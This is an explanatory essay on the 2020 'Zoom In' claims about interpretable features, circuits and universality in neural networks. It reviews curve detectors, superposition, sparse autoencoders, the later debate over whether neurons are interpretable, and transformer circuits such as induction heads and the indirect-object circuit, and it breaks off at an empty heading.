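# The three claims of "Zoom In" about features, circuits and universality in neural networks

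## What the 2020 essay claimed and what it showed

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. In March 2020 six researchers at OpenAI published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) in Distill, an online journal. The essay proposed that networks contain parts a person can understand, that the connections between these parts form understandable algorithms, and that different networks arrive at similar parts. Most interpretability research of the time sought a simple account of a whole network's behaviour, but *Zoom In* argued for studying single neurons and single weights, for thousands of hours if need be. Most of its examples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 program that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

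### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network is a long calculation that runs through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies every activation it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. In InceptionV1 this function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

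activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Training sets the weights of an ordinary network by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's errors, a procedure called gradient descent. This procedure does not reward a neuron for having a meaning that a person could name.

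InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron covers a small window of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so a neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each position. The weight between two neurons therefore depends only on their relative position. In a 5x5 convolution, an earlier neuron connects to a later one through 25 weights, one for each relative position. Researchers can plot these 25 numbers as a small picture, and much of the evidence for circuits consists of such pictures.

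Most language models have a different design, the transformer. It splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image) and carries a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since every module reads from it and writes to it. The modules are either attention heads, which move information between tokens, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons that process each token separately. Studies of circuits in transformers build the circuits from these parts. For example, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines a component as either an entire attention head or a single MLP neuron, at a given position.

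### The three claims

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means it gives one number for each input. They claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions. A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another, and the simplest case is a single neuron. This definition of a feature excludes very little, because even a random direction computes some number. The more substantive claim is about "meaningful features", which respond to a property of the input that someone can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues believe that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable in this sense. They admit exceptions, including a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

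A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights between them. If the features are single neurons, the connections are the network's weights. For two directions n₁ and n₂ in adjacent layers, the connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. Many of the circuits in the essay have fewer than a dozen features. The essay claims that people can study and understand circuits as rigorously as they can features.

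The universality claim is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The authors called their own evidence for it anecdotal, and thought that research on circuits could continue even if the claim turned out to be false.

The title of "Zoom In" refers to the microscope. The essay argues that seeing cells did more than make scientists' work more precise. It changed what they studied, and cellular biology became a new kind of work rather than a more careful zoology. "Zoom In" asks whether visualisations of single neurons might do something similar, on a more modest scale, for the study of neural networks. It models its three claims on those Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists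 still accept the first two, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues cite the mistaken claim on purpose, because they see value in stating a strong version of a belief even at the risk of error, and they label their own three claims speculative.

"Zoom In" presents its claims both as empirical statements about networks and as normative statements about how it is useful to understand them. If many neurons turn out to have no describable meaning, the empirical statement would be weaker, but looking for features could still be the most productive way to study a network. A critic therefore has to decide which kind of statement to dispute. The evidence below bears mainly on the empirical one.

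### Curve detectors

The essay's main example is a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. The authors chose them because they lie between features that most researchers accepted, such as edge detectors, and features that many doubted, such as detectors for ears or faces. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to spend a week on the family's ten neurons but spent months.

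Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them concern what makes the neurons fire.

Feature visualisation starts from noise and changes the pixels to maximise one neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, this reliably produces a curve. Because every change was made to increase the activation, the curve must cause the firing rather than merely accompany it. Cammarata and colleagues still got curves when they added a term that rewards variety among the images.

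An image of this kind is an extreme stimulus, and a neuron could behave differently on photographs, so the essay also argues from dataset examples. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images with no curve. When the chosen neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve of the right orientation. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had labelled many of the images that activated it weakly as having no curve. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

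They put the remainder down to labelling errors and noise, because attribution, a technique that traces an activation back to the earlier neurons that produced it, revealed subtle curves that the labeller had missed. They may well be right, but this uses the network to correct the labels meant to test it. The other experiments are stronger evidence against a hidden second function.

In a cleaner test with synthetic images, simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above average, and colour, brightness and filling made little difference. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The detectors are also fragile, since barely perceptible changes in the drawings' orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

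The argument from joint tuning is that when an image that excites one curve neuron is rotated, that neuron gradually stops firing and the next in the family starts. Together the ten neurons span the full circle, except for two large gaps. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) examined the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Some of the directions it found were curve detectors for missing orientations, which shows that the list of single neurons had left out part of the family.

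In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) go further. Their method, which Cammarata also worked on, groups directions into blocks so that one concept can occupy several dimensions. They conclude that the curve neurons all read from a single continuous curve manifold, a smooth shape in the space of activations. If so, the ten neurons are ten samples of that manifold, and a feature consisting of one number along one direction is too small a unit to describe it.

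### Reading the weights

The other three arguments rely on the circuit: how the network builds the curve detectors, what later neurons do with them, and whether a person can rebuild them.

The mixed3b curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and from smaller, simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. When an early curve detector and a mixed3b detector respond most strongly to the same orientation, the 25 weights between them form an arc of strong positive values in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative values or zeros. Each positive weight raises the mixed3b neuron's sum if the early detector fires at that position. The mixed3b neuron therefore adds up evidence for a short piece of curve tangent to the arc at every point along it.

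The weights from an early detector of the opposing orientation are negative along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the later neuron. When the early and later detectors have close but not identical orientations, the weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the two orientations agree better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one mixed3b detector to the next in the family.

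This reading fits a difference that Cammarata and colleagues measured between the two layers. Curve detectors in the preceding layer, mixed3a, also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not. Inhibition from the opposing orientation would remove that response. The picture is simplified, though, because the plotted weights are the product of two successive convolutions, and multiplying them ignores a ReLU in between. The authors also do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

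Later neurons use the curve detectors in the way one would expect, to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

Reconstruction is the most demanding of the seven arguments. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network around the algorithm they had read from the original weights. One of them set its roughly 50,000 parameters by hand, without consulting the original values. Its artificial curve neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but are less robust to colour and texture. A mistaken reading of the weights would probably not have produced working detectors. The exercise proves that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but it doesn't rule out that the natural neurons also do something else. The natural detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the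 researchers call combing. They have several hypotheses about it but don't favour any of them.

The essay uses high-low frequency detectors to answer the possible objection that its method finds only expected features, such as curves. These neurons fire when one side of their receptive field has fine detail and the other is smooth, as when a sharp object stands before a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in mixed3a and explains how they arise. Their strongest inputs fall into two clusters, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. Each cluster excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the detectors differ only in the spatial arrangement of these inputs. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find object boundaries, and it hardly matters there which side is sharp.

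### Dog heads and recurring patterns

The curve circuit spans two layers. Olah and colleagues also describe a circuit that spans four, to show that the approach works for more abstract features. ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Some of these form two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Over three layers, each pathway builds up its own version of the head and inhibits the other pathway, which sharpens the contrast between them. Both pathways then excite the same later neurons, which respond to a dog's head facing either way.

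The weights here also depend on position. Units that detect a head with a neck are excited by a head only on the correct side of the neck. At the final step, the excitatory regions extend from the centre in different directions for the two poses, so that the snouts converge on the same point.

This surprised the authors, because the network could have used a cruder solution and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They note that some information bypasses the two pathways. Their evidence is also weaker than for curves, because it comes only from reading the weights. They left the obvious test, editing those weights to see whether the later neurons change as predicted, for a future article.

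The dog-head circuit is an example of what the essay calls "unioning over cases", in which the network detects several cases separately and then joins them. This pattern is a motif, the systems biology term for an abstract pattern that recurs in many circuits. The authors suspect that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif makes every circuit that contains it easier to understand.

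Equivariance is the motif behind the curve detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, start from the mathematical definition, in which a function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some group. For curves, x is the image around some point and f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' activations there. Rotating the image by one step has the same effect as moving each activation one place along the list. The weights obey a matching rule: the weight from neuron a to neuron b equals the weight from T(a) to T(b), where T replaces each neuron with its rotated copy. Anyone who understands one curve detector thereby understands most of the other nine. The network also contains families that differ in scale or hue, and in its middle layers many mirrored pairs, such as the dog heads. The symmetry is only approximate.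 Some families have holes, and individual neurons can have exceptions in their wiring.

The researchers tested their understanding by training a new network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tried to tune it, but it learned curve, boundary and fur detectors much like those in InceptionV1. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) later gave a theoretical reason for such symmetry. It proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant and its parameters are identifiable (roughly, the function determines them), then some choice of parameters gives the same function with equivariant layers. InceptionV1 meets the premise only approximately, so the theorem makes its rotated families less mysterious but does not strictly imply them.

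### The doubts of 2020 and the reply

Olah and colleagues wrote at a time when researchers disagreed about whether neural networks learn meaningful features. Several papers had suggested that image networks respond mainly or only to texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see. Others held that uninterpretable features matter more than meaningful ones, or that researchers had misread neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning. "Zoom In" concedes that the dispute is hard to define, partly because people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object.

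The evidence answers the texture objection fairly well for curves, because the neurons fire very strongly at a drawn arc, which has none of the texture of a photograph. But it does not settle the objection for dog heads, where fur is both a texture and a part of the animal.

An early reader raised another doubt, about residual networks. Each block in these very deep networks adds a correction to its input, which suggests gradual adjustment of the data more than an assembly of parts into wholes. The essay reports curve detectors in one residual network, so such features can form there, but it has no evidence on whether they explain most of what such a network computes.

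"Zoom In" compares interpretability to a science without a paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, because its researchers do not agree on what to study or how to judge results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. The essay proposes the standard of natural science, which is to make statements about a particular network that could turn out to be false. Circuits suit this standard because a person who understands one should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits its weights. For a small enough circuit, mathematical reasoning is enough to make the prediction. The essay answers the complaint that this work is too qualitative by pointing out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result.

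"Zoom In" acknowledges that this rigour limits the scope of its claims. A statement about a dozen neurons covers far less than a statement about what a model does, and the essay offers only the expectation that researchers could, with enough effort, break the large statements down into small ones. Another early reader asked what would follow if people could explain 95% of a network's weights and the remaining 5% held something important. Editing the weights of a known circuit cannot answer that, because it tests only the part of the network that people have already explained.

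## Whether features are the basic units

The curve detectors support the first claim, since each seems to have a single function. Olah and colleagues also described two parts of InceptionV1 that fit the claim badly, and much of the later argument about features goes back to those two parts.

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. "Zoom In" calls a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things "polysemantic". It rules out the possibility that the neuron detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because feature visualisation produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing to connect them.

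The other case is a circuit in which InceptionV1 assembles a car detector from detectors for parts such as windows and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal spreads into a set of neurons that otherwise detect dogs. Olah and colleagues presumed that the network was packing more features into that layer than the layer had neurons, and they called this superposition.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. A positive weight from a curve detector to a circle detector means that a curve is evidence for a circle. If each neuron instead responds to five different features, that one weight covers 25 possible connections, and a reader can't tell from the weight alone which of them the network uses. "Zoom In" expresses the hope that researchers could "unfold" such a network into pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

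### Storing more features than there are neurons

The car circuit only suggested superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can occur, using networks small enough to understand completely. Their model squeezes a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

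Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. In the data, which the researchers generated, each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of the recovered values, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

Suppose, for example, that three features share two dimensions, that each feature's direction is an arrow of length 1, that the arrows lie 120 degrees apart, and that b is zero. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then x is (1, 0, 0) and WᵀWx is (1, −½, −½). The two negative numbers are interference from the shared space. The ReLU turns them into zeros, so the output is (1, 0, 0), the same as the input.

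If the first two features are both active at strength 1, WᵀWx is (½, ½, −1), and the ReLU changes this to (½, ½, 0). The output has the right features at half strength. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4 instead, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, so the weaker feature is lost. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel and the output is zero.

The benefit of the arrangement therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have just one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share falls to 43%.

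With 20 features and five dimensions, a trained model without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when features were always active. As the researchers made the features sparser, it stored more of them by using directions that were no longer perpendicular, beginning with the less important features. Few directions can be almost perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, but the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones, but wrote that it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real networks.

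Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also look polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along perpendicular directions that run diagonally between the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic, yet the layer holds no more features than it has neurons. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, as in a transformer's residual stream. No function acts on each number in the stream separately, so one could rotate the space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's output. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single number in the stream has a meaning. The question does make sense in an MLP layer, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

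Evidence from language models was mixed from the start. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained classifiers to detect features of a text from a limited number of neurons. Early layers represented many features through small combinations of neurons, which fits superposition, but middle layers had neurons that each seemed dedicated to one feature.

### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

If a layer does hold features in superposition, a researcher needs a way to find their directions. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes a layer's activations, a, and computes

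f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = Df + d

The encoder E turns the activations into a list f that is usually much longer than a. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions, and f records how strongly each one is present. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in f, so that only a few entries are active for any input. The dictionary's columns have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. The hope is that the dictionary will recover the layer's features if they are sparse directions.

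An SAE found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that were missing from the list of single neurons. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer language model and had a person score neurons and the SAE's dictionary entries for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median dictionary entry scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form any hypothesis about it.

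An interpretable entry is not necessarily a unit that the network uses. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one entry often splits into several narrower ones, for instance from mathematics into its branches, and no dictionary size is obviously the right one. In absorption, an entry that seems to mean "begins with S" fails to activate on certain words beginning with S, because a more specific entry for the word already represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty causes this, since it is lower when one entry is active than when two are. SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. Some of it is information the model uses, since a language model usually predicts text less well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

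Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so a readable dictionary entry cannot on its own be evidence of something the model learned. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

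SAEs have also had disappointing results in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that classifiers built on SAE entries did worse than ordinary linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

Some of these faults may come from the SAE rather than from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features are directions. But that hypothesis also has exceptions. Language models represent the days of the week as positions on a circle in a plane, not as amounts along one line. The continuous curve manifold that Fel and colleagues describe in InceptionV1 is a similar exception.

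Linear tools can still easily read structure arranged in rings. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports counterexamples to the hypothesis that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector, and that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. The counterexamples are steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector steered common language models towards a different task at each of four lengths. Two other vectors each steered for a task of their own, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. These results show that a direction's meaning can depend on its length and on what else is present. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, however, so they do not show that models ordinarily store concepts this way.

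### The return to neurons

The case for SAEs rested on the belief that neurons were too tangled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 essay and now works at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew the evidence that had helped create that belief. Cammarata calls the new essay informal and a working hypothesis.

The car circuit was the only example of superposition that "Zoom In" showed, and the only one that Cammarata ever saw. The paper had assumed that the network stored the car feature in dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the circuit is ordinary generalisation and composition. This objection is central because storing a feature in superposition serves no purpose unless a later part of the network recovers it.

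*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a new account in which neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape common to cats and cars. "Zoom In" had ruled out this kind of shared property in 2020. The V shape would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

The new experiments on image networks are more persuasive than either rereading. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. With later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which divided into separate types in larger networks. If lack of room caused unrelated things to share neurons, such sharing should have been most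 common in the small versions. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, tracked its least interpretable neurons, and found that they grew into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

He calls this growth recursive generalisation. A neuron in a language model that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The idea comes from Goh, Cammarata and colleagues' 2021 study of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which found neurons for abstract subjects. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

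For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can activate positively or negatively, and the audit assesses each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

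Outside Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for describing what a language model computes. Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts.

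They first switched off (ablated) the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with much larger effects than the rest. Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the reversible damage caused by ablating it. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

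The simulation and writing tests are demanding. The 95% figure is less impressive, because random text is seldom related to a given neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also changed the criterion, judging a neuron mainly by its function in the network and only secondarily by the similarity of the texts that activate it. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise focused on what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so one can ask which concepts that vector carries. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer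 of the Bible's fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description based on the inputs did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though these neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

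### What the critics dispute

The most direct numerical reply is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured sparsity in 23 open models. It took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

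| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Goodfire figure also left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts. inneratom-ai have not yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire tested.

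The neurons could still all have clear meanings, even if a model uses 286,000 of them on a token. But each neuron would be only a small part of an explanation, and the explanation gets longer as models grow.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected along similar lines. According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This is compatible with the 90% figure, because identifying a neuron's main function doesn't explain how thousands of neurons produce an answer. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. All three spoke before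 the November studies, which address Potts's complaint that the essay is a hunch better than his complaint that it doesn't make the problems easier. Cammarata concedes that some readers took the claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Neurons could be mostly clean even if superposition is real. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for roughly this position in models near full capacity. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream needs compression more, because every layer writes to it. Linsefors also cites results from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. The MLPs had fewer working components than neurons, whereas superposition should produce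 more.

Toy models do not settle the point about MLPs. In one, 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions. The model's advantage came from a residual connection, not from sharing neurons between functions as it had seemed. A modified version probably does share its neurons.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their main concern is that compression in the residual stream would make circuits hard to read even with a perfect list of features. Features in different layers connect through the stream, and multiplying the weights along the way gives a "virtual weight" between any two of them. Because the stream is too narrow to keep all the features apart, some virtual weights arise only because features share space, and these are either useless or harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights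 joined features that never fired together in millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights alone could easily mistake such a connection for part of a circuit.

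## Whether circuits explain what language models do

Interference can make weights misleading, so most researchers who look for circuits in language models intervene on the model instead of reading its weights. They switch off a part of the model, or replace its activation with one from another input, and measure how the output changes.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* from whole attention heads, which they note are coarser units than the features used in "Zoom In". Most studies of language models also start with a behaviour and search for the parts that produce it, whereas Olah and colleagues started with a feature and asked how the network builds it.

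### Induction heads

In 2021 Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which separates the choice of tokens an attention head reads from the content it writes. Leaving out some scaling, the calculation for a current position t and an earlier position s is

score(t, s) = xₜ W_QK xₛᵀ

output(t) = Σₛ A(t, s) · xₛ W_OV

Here xₜ is the residual stream at position t. A(t, s) is the score converted into a share of attention, and the shares over all positions add up to 1. W_QK is the product of two smaller matrices, one that turns xₜ into a "query" and one that turns xₛ into a "key". The score is high when the query and key match. W_OV determines what the head adds to the residual stream based on the tokens it attends to.

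With this framework the researchers could explain very small models almost completely, and in them they found the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Bell" once and later repeats "Anna", and each name is a single token. Two heads in different layers together predict "Bell":

1. At "Bell", the earlier head attends to the token just before it, and writes into the residual stream at "Bell" that this token was "Anna".
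2. At the second "Anna", the later head's query matches any key that carries the information "the previous token was Anna". The key at "Bell" does, so the head attends to "Bell".
3. The later head copies what it attends to. It raises the logit of "Bell", the score from which the model computes that token's probability.

The later head is the induction head. Its keys depend on the earlier head's output, so it can form in a two-layer attention-only model but not in a one-layer model. The rule works for any two tokens, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no memorised list of word pairs could complete.

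The researchers also propose a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads, in a looser version that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, perform most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they mean that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more text to draw on, and they measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. Models with more than one layer acquired most of this ability in a short early phase, when their induction heads also formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

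For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, so something else that develops in the same phase could be responsible. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in a range of models and reported in 2025 that learning a task from a few examples depends mostly on a different type, "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training. The mechanism of an induction head is therefore much better established than the extent of its contribution to a large model's behaviour.

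### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues studied a more complicated behaviour in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it rated the right name as more likely than the other 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

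A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The researchers found 26 heads in seven groups that carry it out.

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
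| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" only if someone ablates the regular name movers |

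According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal from the S-inhibition heads mainly encodes whether to avoid the first or the second name in the opening clause, regardless of what those names are.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence with one head's output replaced by its output on the other version, and let the effect reach the logits only by routes that pass through no other attention head. The resulting change in the logit difference measures the head's direct effect. Replacing the output of any of three late heads lowered the difference sharply, and these were the name movers. The researchers then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the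 four S-inhibition heads, and continued back through the model in the same way.

They also checked what the heads do. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested how well its circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over sentences with unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did worse on completeness, which requires that ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model have similar effects. It failed the hardest completeness tests, so it probably lacks some heads that the model uses.

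The researchers also left all the MLPs running. Ablating every MLP except the first layer's made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains how the attention heads route the names but takes the MLPs' contribution as given. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores like the 87% can also change considerably with details of the ablation.

Ablation is meant to measure a component's importance by how much the model's performance drops when the component is disabled. When researchers ablate the name movers, the backup name movers make up for some of the loss, so a researcher who relied on ablation alone would underestimate the name movers.

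Methods such as edge attribution patching automate much of the manual search for circuits. They use gradients to estimate the importance of all parts of a model at once, instead of patching each part separately. Naseem (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that researchers must still set a threshold for what belongs in the circuit, and that these methods may miss circuits spread over many parts.

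### Attribution graphs

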